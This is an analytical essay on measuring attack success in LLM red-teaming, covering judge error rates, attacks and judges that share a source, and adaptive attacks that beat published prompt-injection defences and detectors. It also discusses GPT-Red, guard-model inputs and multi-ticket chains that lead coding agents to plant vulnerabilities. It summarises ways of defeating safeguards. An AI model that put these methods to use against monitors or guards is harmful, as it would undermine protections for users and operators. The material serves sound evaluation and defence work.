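Suppose 10% of attacks work and the judge catches 90% of those. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the failed attacks, the measured success rate is 0.09 + 0.018, or 10.8%. If it wrongly flags 20% of them, the measured rate is 0.09 + 0.18, or 27%, although the target is no weaker.

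False alarms matter because failed attacks outnumber successful ones nine to one. A false-alarm rate of 1.1% would offset the missed successes, and anything higher inflates the reported success rate. The problem is worse for safer targets. If only 1% of attacks work, a judge with the same *t* and a false-alarm rate of 2% reports 2.9%, almost three times the true rate.

A tester who knows *t* and *f* can work backwards:

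*p* = (measured success − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

For the 27% result, this gives 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%. Garak allows for detector error in its confidence intervals if it has the detector's error rates. Otherwise, according to garak's *Reporting*, it assumes a perfect detector, with *t* at 100% and *f* at zero.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) give the counts needed to calculate both rates for real judges. They attacked two Llama models with GCG, using all 520 AdvBench prompts, and ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers. The first author labelled every answer and found 48 successes. The table shows five of the judges.

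| Judge | Successes caught (*t*) | False alarms (*f*) | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6% |
| List of refusal phrases | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 992 (2.7%) | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 of 48 (94%) | 20 of 992 (2.0%) | 6.3% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 27 of 48 (56%) | 6 of 992 (0.6%) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 of 48 (27%) | 45 of 992 (4.5%) | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 39 of 48 (81%) | 8 of 992 (0.8%) | 4.5% |

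OpenAI Moderation missed almost three quarters of the successful attacks but raised about as many false alarms, so its measured success rate is only one point too high. A plausible success rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge is accurate.

The refusal-phrase judge, which counts any answer without a listed phrase as a success, is close to a same-source judge because its phrase list, AdvBench and GCG all come from one 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. It overstated the success rate by 1.9 points, while Llama Guard, which has a different origin, overstated it by 1.6. The shared origin seems to have made little difference here, although the comparison is rough because it relies on 48 successes and one annotator.

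### What a shared source does to the errors

A shared source can raise *f* if it labels a harmless request as a violation, as with the dating-app prompt that Chouldechova and colleagues found. That prompt comes from a set that Chu and colleagues wrote from AI companies' usage policies. The set also includes ten "political activities" prompts, a category for which Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared these ten prompts with OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, might violate it in seven and would not violate it in two. One borderline prompt asks whether the model can help build an AI system for political lobbying. The model can truthfully say yes without doing any lobbying, but a judge that checks only for compliance would count that answer as a successful attack.

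False alarms also accumulate when an attacker uses the judge to help choose an answer. Suppose the attacker collects 50 harmless answers to one request and needs only one to be accepted. If *f* is 2% and the errors are independent, the judge will accept at least one 64% of the time. Similar answers tend to get the same verdict, so the true figure is probably lower.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an example of this with Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a prompt and picks the answer a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, which they estimated from human labels. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back successes the judge missed, so the corrected rates may be too low.

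Using the final judge to select answers doesn't always raise the success rate much. When Chouldechova and colleagues used a separate scoring model instead, the rate fell only modestly. But the two models were trained in the same way on similar data, so they probably shared many errors.

Using one taxonomy for both the attacks and the judge can also hide harms that the taxonomy omits. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and in the test by Wan and colleagues, 23 of the 35 successful attacks it missed were requests for misinformation. Those misses were visible only because AdvBench contains such requests. If the attacks had been drawn from OpenAI Moderation's own categories, they would not have included requests for misinformation, and the judge's *t* would have looked better.

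### Garak's detectors compared with other judges

Erez, Hofman and colleagues tested how much garak's results depend on its detectors (*When Scanners Lie*, 2026). They ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category and three runs per model. They scored each of the roughly 23,000 answers with garak's default detector and with Grok-4.1, a general-purpose model given a general rubric for attack success.

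The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in one category to 97% in a category meant to make the model support false claims.

To estimate which judge was right, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the answers in those 22 categories, without showing it the judges' verdicts. The table shows how often each judge matched GPT-5.2.

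| Attack category | Garak's detector | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| TAP, in which a model refines the attack | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Replay of leaked text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Average of 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

Garak's detectors did better than Grok in four categories, though by only 0.3 points in one of them. A simple text match can work well when success means printing a particular string. Replacing the detectors in only the few categories with the most to gain raised average accuracy to 82% and added $0.15 to the cost of each scan. Replacing all of them cost $5.25.

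The first author also labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 counted ten failed attacks as successes and missed four successful ones, so it overstated the success rate in this sample by three percentage points.

The paper's best-known figure is that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way depending on the judge. This is an upper limit on the difference between judges, not a measured difference. For each category, Erez and colleagues took the share of answers on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, then added it to Grok's success rate and subtracted it to get a range. If two judges disagree on 33 of 100 answers, their success rates differ by 33 points only if every disagreement goes the same way. If 17 go one way and 16 the other, the rates differ by one point. The accuracy table implies an even wider range for controversial topics,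 about 40 points.

That figure compares two general-purpose models and doesn't involve Garak's own detectors. Applying the same method to the detectors gives an upper limit of 98 points for misleading claims and an average of 28 across the 22 categories, though the actual differences may again be smaller. If a detector is wrong 98% of the time, the success rate it reports is roughly the share of attacks that failed, so that rate would look correct if half of the attacks had worked.

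The study is good evidence that judges disagree, but it doesn't isolate the effect of taking attacks and detectors from the same source. Unlike Grok, garak's detectors are paired with particular probes and mostly use fixed rules, and either difference could explain the 17-point gap in average accuracy. The study also used only garak's attacks, so it can't show whether the detectors would do better or worse on attacks from elsewhere.

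The reference labels are not independent of garak either. GPT-5.2's instructions gave each probe's goal and defined success as achieving it, and the human annotator also used criteria specific to each attack. Their 93% agreement suggests that GPT-5.2 applies garak's goals much as a person would, but it doesn't show that achieving those goals is harmful. Seven of GPT-5.2's ten false alarms were on encoded text and terminal control codes, where it tended to count partial decoding as full success. Sharing the attack's goal with the rubric could cause such errors, but GPT-5.2 could also have simply misapplied the rubric.

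### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The underlying quantities must be comparable, which rules out comparing an attack that gets one try with one that gets hundreds. The measurements must also be valid, meaning the prompts represent the harm in question and the judge detects it.

Using one judge for both systems isn't enough to meet the second condition. In their example, attacks on each of two systems really succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, a 14-point difference that comes entirely from the judge. These rates fit a judge with a *t* of 90% and an *f* of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second.

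If *t* and *f* are the same for both systems, the measured difference is (*t* − *f*) times the true one. With the earlier values of 90% and 20%, true rates of 10% and 50% become 27% and 55%. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 28, but the order stays the same as long as *t* is larger than *f*. Such a judge can reverse a ranking only if its error rates differ between the systems or attacks.

Wan and colleagues found such differences. By their human labels, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, which is too close to rank the two models. HarmBench's classifier reported 4.4% and 1.9%, mainly because it missed misinformation from Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation reported 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it flagged Llama 3's refusals to help with bombs and other weapons. After correction for multiple comparisons, only OpenAI Moderation's difference was statistically significant.

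A shared source could make these errors differ between scanners if each scanner's judge is more likely to count that scanner's own attacks as successful. Orq's *Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks* compares three tools, but Orq makes one of them, Evaluatorq, and also offers the kind of judge panel it recommends. Each tool generated its own attacks and scored them with its own judge. Orq then had three outside models score the same attacks and took the majority verdict. DeepTeam ranked first when scored by its own judge and last when scored by the panel, which gave Orq's tool the highest success rates.

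The success rates from the tools' own judges were between 0.86 and 2.47 times the panel's. If the true rate were 10% and a judge caught 90% of successes, a false-alarm rate of about 17% would produce the factor of 2.47. But the panel may have made errors too, and Orq reports no human labels to check it against. The panel could also have missed successes that DeepTeam's judge detected, because DeepTeam doesn't export its intermediate steps. Orq doesn't report how each tool's judge scored the other tools' attacks, so the results don't show whether a judge is lenient in general or favours its own tool's attacks.

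### Crossing attack sources with judges

Two tests replaced only the judge, and neither found that the original judge had inflated the results. In AgentRedBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was both attacker and judge. Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 judge 178 attempts again, and the two judges disagreed about harm in 14 of them. Only GPT-5.4 found harm in 11 of those, and only Haiku did in the other three. *REPRO* (2026), which describes a program that evolves attack prompts, reports that replacing its judge with GPT-4 or a Mistral model would raise its success rates. That test kept the original rubric, and Dingeto and Leeney did not test a different set of definitions, so neither result shows what happens when the attacks and the judge share a policy text.

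To measure that effect, a team needs at least two independently written policy texts, A and B. It generates attacks from each, sends them all to the same target and saves the answers. It then runs two judges on every answer, one using policy A and the other policy B. Both judges should use the same model and prompt layout, so that only the policy differs.

In the invented results below, 10% of the attacks from each source really work.

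| Attacks from | Judge's policy | *t* | *f* | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 90% | 12% | 19.8% |
| A | B | 70% | 4% | 10.6% |
| B | A | 70% | 6% | 12.4% |
| B | B | 90% | 8% | 16.2% |

The effect of sharing a source is the interaction between attack source and judge. It is the average success rate when the two match minus the average when they don't:

interaction = ½ [(19.8 + 16.2) − (10.6 + 12.4)] = 6.5 points

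As with the home bonus for PolicyGuard and DynaGuard, a judge's general leniency and the difficulty of the attacks cancel out.

The team can calculate the interaction without human labels, but it needs them to interpret the result. In this example, 2 of the 6.5 points come from the higher *t*, because each judge recognises more of the real successes among its own attacks, and the other 4.5 come from extra false alarms. Without labels, the team might treat all 6.5 points as error. The annotators should not see the judges' verdicts, and they should use the definition of harm in the claim the team wants to make. That definition may differ from the ones in both policies.

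Labelling every answer may be unnecessary. In the test by Wan and colleagues, the eight judges disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 answers, and those contained 39 of the 48 successes. The team should still label a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that, on some harmful requests, its judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

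Garak already lets users run a different detector on the answers to a probe, but a detector that searches for "[DAN]" would be useless on most other attacks. The design works best with judges that can apply a written policy to any answer.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, used a similar design to study answer quality. They trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had those three large models judge the small ones in pairs. For each pair, they compared a small model's win rate under the judge that had written its training data with its average win rate under two judges. The average relative increase was between 13% and 37% for pairs involving Gemini, but between −1.5% and 2.3% when GPT-4o was paired with Llama. The sizes may not carry over to attacks, but a team that tested only GPT-4o and Llama would have found almost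 no effect, which is a reason to test more than two sources.

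## Defences tested again by attackers who know them

Even with independent attacks and an independent judge, a test usually uses prompts written in advance. A real attacker can send a prompt, see it fail and change it. Researchers call an attack adaptive if its author designs or adjusts it with knowledge of the defence.

A fixed attack set, even an independent one, gives only an upper limit on protection against an attacker who knows the defence. Suppose a detector flags 60 of 100 attacks that outsiders wrote, each with a different goal. An attacker with the same 100 goals could resend the 40 prompts that got through and rework the other 60. Those 40 would still get through, so if even one reworked prompt does too, the detector stops fewer than 60% of the attacks.

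An adaptive test also gives an upper limit on a defence's robustness, since a better attacker may exist. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) states that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most. The table shows three results on AgentDojo.

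| Defence | What it does | Attack success, fixed attacks | Attack success, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Nasr and colleagues criticise two common ways of testing defences. Developers reuse published attack prompts, or they run a general-purpose automatic attack with a small budget and don't adapt it to the defence. Both make a defence look strong by testing it against an attacker who makes little effort to beat it.

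The high rates are evidence that these defences can be beaten, but not that they are easy to beat. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. For the detectors, its automatic attack also received the detector's confidence score, which an outsider often can't see. However, hiding information from attackers would not have been enough to protect the defences. More than 500 people entered a competition to attack some of them with limited information, and together they beat every challenge. That result reflects the best of many attackers, not the success rate of a typical one.

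### Source loss and adaptive loss

Nasr and colleagues also warn that defences can overfit to small public attack sets. An overfitted defence does worse on any unfamiliar attack, even one written without knowledge of it. Overfitting is therefore a separate problem from attackers adapting to a defence, although both can contribute to a rise in attack success from 1% to 95%.

An invented detector shows the difference. It catches 95% of attacks written from its own taxonomy, 60% of attacks from an independent source, and 15% when an attacker adapts to it. The total fall has two parts:

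95 − 15 = (95 − 60) + (60 − 15) = 35 + 45

The 35 points are the source loss, and the 45 points are the adaptive loss. If the developer claims that the detector stops adaptive attackers, the score is inflated by the full 80 points, but the shared taxonomy accounts for only 35 of them. An independent test would have lowered the advertised score to 60%, still 45 points too high for that claim, so blaming circularity for all 80 points would overstate what such a test can fix. A second detector with scores of 95%, 93% and 15% would also lose 80 points, but only 2 of them because of the source.

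The split is only meaningful if all three tests use the same goals, threshold and number of tries. If results are independent, a detector that catches 60% of attacks has a 1.7% chance of catching eight in a row. If the adaptive attacker gets eight tries and the fixed set allows one, the extra tries alone could explain the whole 45 points.

Fomin makes a similar distinction, describing leave-one-dataset-out testing and the attacks by Nasr and colleagues as complementary checks. Few studies run both on one defence, so separating source loss from the effect of adaptation and retries usually requires other evidence. Spotlighting appeared about three months before AgentDojo, so its designers can't have fitted it to AgentDojo's attacks, and adaptation and retries must explain almost all of its loss of about 94 points. The same is true of prompt-shield's sequence detector, which went from catching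 19 attacks in 20 to catching none. MetaSecAlign appeared a year after AgentDojo and was trained on attack examples, so its loss may include some source loss.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same in *BrowseSafe++*. They tested seven AI agents that read web pages, using 1,024 tasks and injections found mostly on real websites. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent. When a program could revise each failed injection, with up to 64 attempts in all, success rose to between 31% and 95%. The change of source did not contribute to this rise, but retries might have. Sending each original injection 64 times would show how much retries contribute.

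The team also put a detector in front of one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector, which was trained on other pages from the same benchmark, blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections.

| Attack success | Original injection | Within 8 attempts | Within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the detector | 4.0% | 78.9% | 93.6% |
| With the detector | 1.4% | 60.4% | 84.2% |

The 94.5% is a same-source score, and most of the pages used to measure it posed little danger, since the agent resisted 96% of the original injections on its own. Against an adaptive attacker, the detector lowered the success rate by 19 points within 8 attempts but by only 9 points within 64. Its source loss is unknown because Chen and colleagues did not test it on attacks from other sources.

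Adaptive results also depend on the attacker. The attacker in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a small budget and could see only whether an attack had worked. Against an agent protected by PIGuard, the success rate was zero for fixed attacks and 28.0% for adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues' attacker, which could see PIGuard's confidence score, reached 71%. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks on PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and a third defence reached at most 50.0%. The agents and tasks also differed, so none of these figures is a general adaptive success rate for PIGuard.

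Some defences lost little or nothing. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, still worked against the attacks by Ma and colleagues. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 adaptive attacks against a filter on a model's output, and nothing leaked. Neither defence has to recognise the attack's wording, which may be why rewording didn't help. In the tests by Deep, Emmons and colleagues, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but the strongest lasted 247 to 277 rounds and would have passed a test that stopped after 200.

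### The sources of GPT-Red's evaluation sets

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections, then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) disclose in *GPT-Red* that some of their evaluation sets are model-generated and therefore closer to the training distribution, while others come from human red-teaming.

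For direct injections, which a user types into a chat, five of the six sets came from attacker models and one from players of an online game. GPT-5.6 did much better than GPT-5.1 on all six. On one of the model-generated sets, the share of attacks resisted rose from 5.2% to 95.9%. For injections hidden in tool outputs and files, the results differ by source:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Fixed or adaptive | Attacks resisted |
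|---|---|---|
| Model-generated, held out of training | Fixed | from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| Written by people for a 2025 competition | Fixed | 100% |
| Written by GPT-Red for a copy of that competition | Adaptive | over 96% |

GPT-5.6 did worse on the held-out attacks from its own training source than on the human ones, although a shared source should have made the held-out attacks easier to resist. They were probably harder attacks. For one of the held-out sets, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the half of GPT-Red's attacks that worked less often and tested it on the half that worked more often. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), also reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

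Attacks from different sources therefore also differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't show how much the shared source raised any score. A fairer test would match human and GPT-Red attacks by how often they beat GPT-5.1, which had not trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and then compare them on GPT-5.6.

The 100% result also comes from fixed attacks, which people had written against earlier models. GPT-Red did adapt to GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an adaptive test can also share a source with the defence. Wallace and colleagues list no evaluation in which people, or an unrelated attacker model, adapted to GPT-5.6. The figure of over 96% is an average over attempts, so an attacker who can keep trying would probably succeed more often than it suggests.

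### What the guard was allowed to read

A test can also go wrong because of the inputs testers give the defence. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) placed the guard model WildGuard in front of two other models and sent 100 harmful requests in each test. When the guard blocked a prompt, a fixed refusal replaced the model's answer, so the team could count the guard's blocks separately from the model's own refusals.

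| What the guard read | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The encoded attack, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoded attack | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

An attacker can bring about either of the first two situations. The third, in which the guard reads the plain request, can occur only in a test, because a deployed guard receives only the encoded prompt. The attack success rate fell from 25–48% when the guard read the encoded prompt to 1% when it read the plain request.

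A stronger attack would not expose this fault. If the attacker disguised the same requests better, the guard would still read them in plain form and block 98 of 100. A guard that read the disguised prompts would probably block fewer than before, so the reported score would be further from the true one. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the older question of what a test may withhold from the attacker.

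The size of the error depends on how a defence uses the text. It was 12 to 36 points for ECSO, which rechecks an answer and can write a new one, but there was no significant difference for SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases the prompt and takes a vote among the answers. Zhang and colleagues traced the fault to released code that used one prompt field for both the attack and the original request. They found a similar risk in some other code but no other results inflated by it, so the fault may be rare. A tester can check for it by logging the text each stage of the defence receives and comparing it with what the attacker sent.

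Counting the two kinds of refusal separately would also help explain other results. In Liu's audit, PIGuard missed between a fifth and a quarter of AgentDojo's attacks at its default threshold, yet no fixed attack succeeded against the agent it protected in the test by Ma and colleagues. The agent may have ignored the attacks that PIGuard missed, or the two teams may have used different attacks.

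### Ordinary traffic

One argument for fixed tests is that few attackers will ever study a particular detector, so worst-case results are a poor guide to its everyday performance. Some evidence from Google supports this. The company searched archives of the public web, each with two to three billion pages, for prompt injections. Most of those it found were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business. Few were advanced attacks, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

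Both Google's search and the BrowseSafe++ collection may make ordinary attacks look simpler than they are. Google began by searching for well-known phrases, and Chen and colleagues took their real-world examples from pages that a classifier or a list of text patterns had flagged. Both methods are less likely to find an injection that avoids familiar wording.

The importance of rare adaptive attacks depends on how much damage they do. Suppose 2% of the attacks on the invented detector are adaptive. The detector then stops 59% of all attacks, almost exactly its independent-source score. Of every 1,000 attacks, 392 ordinary ones and 17 adaptive ones get through. If each successful adaptive attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the adaptive attacks do more than four times as much damage in total as the ordinary ones.

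Each kind of test supports a different claim:

| Test | What a high score supports | What a low score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, same source | The detector works as designed on attacks like those in its source | The detector is faulty or weak even on familiar attacks |
| Fixed, independent source | It catches attacks like these from people who have not adapted to it | It handles these attacks badly, because they are unfamiliar or hard |
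| Adaptive | Attackers with the stated knowledge and budget mostly failed | Attackers with that knowledge and budget can beat it |

Shire and Kim limit their claims for PIDS-Bench to attackers who get no feedback from the detector and don't adapt. A ProtectAI classifier caught 85.8% of their attacks, while Nasr and colleagues beat a ProtectAI detector more than 90% of the time. The two results are compatible. A company could use the first to estimate how many routine injections such a detector would stop, but should consider the second before relying on the detector to protect an agent that can send money.

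## Checks that benchmark authors have run on their own circularity

An outsider found the overlap between PIGuard's training data and BIPIA, but developers know best how they built their own tests. In three projects from 2026, developers checked their own benchmarks for circularity.

### Four rules that matched the test

AgentTrust is a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as a shell command or a web request, and then allows it, warns about it, blocks it or sends it for review. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) uses the term "self-refereeing" for testing such a program on a benchmark written by the program's own author.

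The project's first benchmark has 300 proposed actions in six categories, such as file operations and credential exposure. Some of the attacks send data to invented domains such as evil.com, and four AgentTrust rules matched those names. Yang moved the four rules to a separate file that the product doesn't load. AgentTrust gave the right verdict on 97.0% of the actions with the four rules and 95.0% without them, a difference of six actions.

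The comparison isolates the effect of the four rules, because nothing else changed. But those rules are only the most obvious case of fitting to the benchmark, since Yang also used the 300 actions to guide the development of the other 170 rules. Across versions of AgentTrust, accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 44.3% with 22 rules to 94.0% with 68 and 97.7% with 86. Part of that rise is real improvement, since a rule against deleting system files is useful anywhere, but these figures can't separate it from fitting to the test.

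### A second corpus from the same project

Yang then built a corpus of 630 actions, many of them involving tools that the first benchmark left out, such as build commands for Kotlin and Scala. Yang calls the corpus independent. It is independent of the first benchmark but not of the person who wrote the rules, since the paper has a single author and names no outside contributor.

Yang froze AgentTrust's rules before writing the corpus, so a single run would have tested them on unfamiliar actions. But Yang then added rules for scenarios that AgentTrust missed and kept those scenarios in the test, much as Maiorano did with AdvBench. Yang discloses this and does not claim a result on unseen data, but omits the score from before the additions, which would have been the most useful one. Readers can't tell from the rule count how much changed either, because Yang reports 170 rules for both the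 frozen version and the tested one.

With the added rules, AgentTrust scored 96.7% in the main results but 95.4% in two other tables. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The separate accuracies for safe, moderately risky and dangerous actions average to about 95%, so the lower figure is probably right.

Yang also tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, on the 630 actions. It scored 85.1%, ten points below AgentTrust. The published rates imply roughly these numbers of errors:

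| Type of error | AgentTrust | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action not allowed (of 188) | 4 | 6 |
| Dangerous action allowed, with or without a warning (of 344) | 22 | 6 |
| Any other disagreement with the label | 3 | 82 |
| Total | 29 | 94 |

DeepSeek let through far fewer dangerous actions. AgentTrust's lead comes entirely from the other disagreements, which involve actions labelled "warn" and dangerous actions that DeepSeek sent for review instead of blocking.

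Whether an action deserves a warning or a block is partly a matter of policy, and Yang wrote both AgentTrust's policy and the labels. Yang's rubric for the first benchmark required at least a warning for any action that touched certain credential files, and AgentTrust has rules for some of the same files. DeepSeek's prompt asked for a verdict but didn't include the rubric. Yang doesn't say how the 630 actions were labelled, but if the criteria were similar, AgentTrust's ten-point lead reflects agreement with those criteria more than an ability to recognise danger.

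The second corpus did show the value of the part of AgentTrust that decodes disguised commands. Switching it off made no difference on the first benchmark but raised the share of missed attacks from 6.4% to 15.7% on the second. Switching off the part that detects attacks spread over several actions changed nothing on either, because both consist of single actions, a gap Yang acknowledges. The second corpus covered new tools, but it came from the same author and left out the same kind of attack.

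### Models that helped to build the test

MOSAIC-Bench tests coding agents on attacks that are each split into three work tickets. Each ticket looks like a routine request, but an agent that carries out all three leaves a security hole in a web application. An attack counts as successful if a program can then exploit the hole. The benchmark has 199 of these attacks, and they succeeded against nine agents at rates between 53% and 86%.

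Four language models helped the developers generate and select the chains, and three of them were also among the nine agents tested. Attacks succeeded an average of 60.1% of the time against these three and 69.9% against the other six.

Helping to build the benchmark could bias a model's score in either direction. A model may propose tickets that look harmless to itself, and so fall for the chains more often than other models do. It may also be good at recognising the kinds of trap it helped to design, which would lower its attack success rate and make it look safer than it is. The builders' attack success rate was ten points lower than that of the other models, which is evidence against the first effect and consistent with the second. The developers describe the builders as trailing the others, but a lower attack success rate is a better result for a coding agent on a safety test.

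The gap could also have nothing to do with building, since some models are simply more cautious. Nine agents are too few to tell. Their rates span 33 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 11. The standard error of the difference between a group of three and a group of six is then

11 × √(1/3 + 1/6) ≈ 8 points

The builders' average minus the others' has a 95% interval of about −28 to +9 points. Adding more chains would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of agents. The developers therefore claim only "no detectable advantage at this sample size" and state that the test does not rule out circularity.

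Their code review results allow another rough check. Ten models, including the four builders, reviewed the vulnerable code. If the builders had an advantage, they would wrongly approve fewer changes. Comparing each builder with another model from the same company removes some of the differences in general caution. Anthropic's builder, Opus 4.6, approved 18.1% of the changes, while Sonnet 4.6 approved 21.6%. xAI's builder also did better than its sibling, but the other two builders, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worse than GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash. Doing better in two of four comparisons is no sign of an advantage, although sibling models may share one.

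Cross-testing, which Mutz and colleagues proposed for intrusion detection, would be a stronger design. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* for translation into English from four languages with little training data. Each of three models wrote a set of texts, translated all three sets and scored the translations of its own set. The table gives each translator's average rank, where 1 is best.

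| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the others. For Claude, that is 1.12 − 1.67, or −0.55 places. The size of the bias ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 places when the models both wrote the texts and scored the answers, but only from 0.09 to 0.24 when a separate translation metric did the scoring. So writing the test and judging the answers both contributed to the bias.

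Three models were enough for this test because each was compared with itself across hundreds of texts, but the result covers only those three. MOSAIC-Bench could include the same kind of test if the model that proposed each chain is known.

### Separate code with shared concepts

PerceptFence removes passwords, card numbers and other sensitive text from a shared screen before an AI assistant reads it. In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) report that the full system gave the expected result on all eleven of their hand-written examples, but they treat this only as a consistency check. They then wrote a generator that made 9,600 cases, each disguising a secret in one of eleven ways, such as inserting spaces between digits. A separate program checks whether anyone could still recover the secret after redaction.

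The checker shares no code with the redactor, so a programming error in one doesn't automatically appear in the other. But the same two people decided what counts as a disguise and how to undo it, so both programs can make the same mistake. Suppose neither program allows for digits written as words, and a screen shows a card number as "four one one one" and so on. The redactor leaves the number there. The checker looks for digits, finds none and records the secret as removed, which raises the score.

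Negi and Beshane admit that the redactor and the checker share ideas about converting text to a standard form. They also found a password, disguised with Greek letters, that the redactor removes but the checker can't detect. The checker would therefore credit even a tool that left that password on the screen.

Their most informative step was to declare which disguises the redactor had rules for before scoring it. They also ran Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for removing personal data, on 2,400 of the cases.

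| Secrets removed | Covered disguises | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptFence | 63.5% | 56.9% | 15.4% |
| Presidio | 29.4% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

PerceptFence did 48 points worse on disguises outside its rules, while Presidio did 6 points worse. If Presidio's 6 points reflect how much harder those disguises are, the limits of PerceptFence's rules account for about 42 of its 48 points. This estimate is rough because Presidio was not built for passwords or injected instructions, which make up part of the test.

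Negi and Beshane changed the test once after seeing results. One disguise was supposed to insert control characters between the letters of a secret, but the generator had put them around it, leaving the secret intact. PerceptFence scored 100% on that disguise before the correction and about 9% after it.

For a later test, they rendered screens as images and read them with text-recognition software. They kept three of the eight screen types out of development, froze the rules and ran the final test once.

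| Secrets removed | Five familiar screen types, new values | Three held-out screen types |
|---|---|---|
| PerceptFence | 87.5% | 97.4% |
| Presidio | 67.5% | 45.9% |
| gitleaks, a scanner for passwords and keys | 24.8% | 9.0% |

PerceptFence did 10 points better on the held-out types, while the other tools did 22 and 16 points worse, so the held-out screens were not easier in general. They may have contained more of the secrets that only PerceptFence targets. PerceptFence may also have benefited because one AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, drafted both the new rules and the screens, including the held-out ones.

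PerceptFence kept only 76% of the useful terms on the held-out screens, compared with 93% in the test as a whole, and it removed the address of a server every time it appeared.

### Remedies in order of what they break

The remedies below run from the easiest shared element to remove to the hardest.

| What the test and detector share | Remedy | Case | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Remove test-only rules, write a separate judge, search for copies | AgentTrust's four rules, PerceptFence's checker | The same phrases, written twice |
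| Wording | Generate new values, or have someone else rephrase the attacks | PerceptFence's random secrets | The same author's choice of attacks |
| Author | Have uninvolved people write the attacks and labels | None of the three | Ideas that both authors took from the same lists |
| Concepts | Judge by an observed effect, and let outsiders pursue a goal by any means | MOSAIC-Bench's working exploits, for judging only | Harms that nobody checks for |

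Removing a harder element doesn't always remove the easier ones, since an outside author may still use the same stock phrases. Conversely, one team wrote both the chains and the exploits in MOSAIC-Bench, but its judging avoids shared concepts because running an exploit doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what dangerous code looks like. The developers checked 100 reported successes by hand and confirmed all of them. But each exploit tests only for the vulnerability its chain was designed to create, so an agent that introduces a different one still counts as secure.

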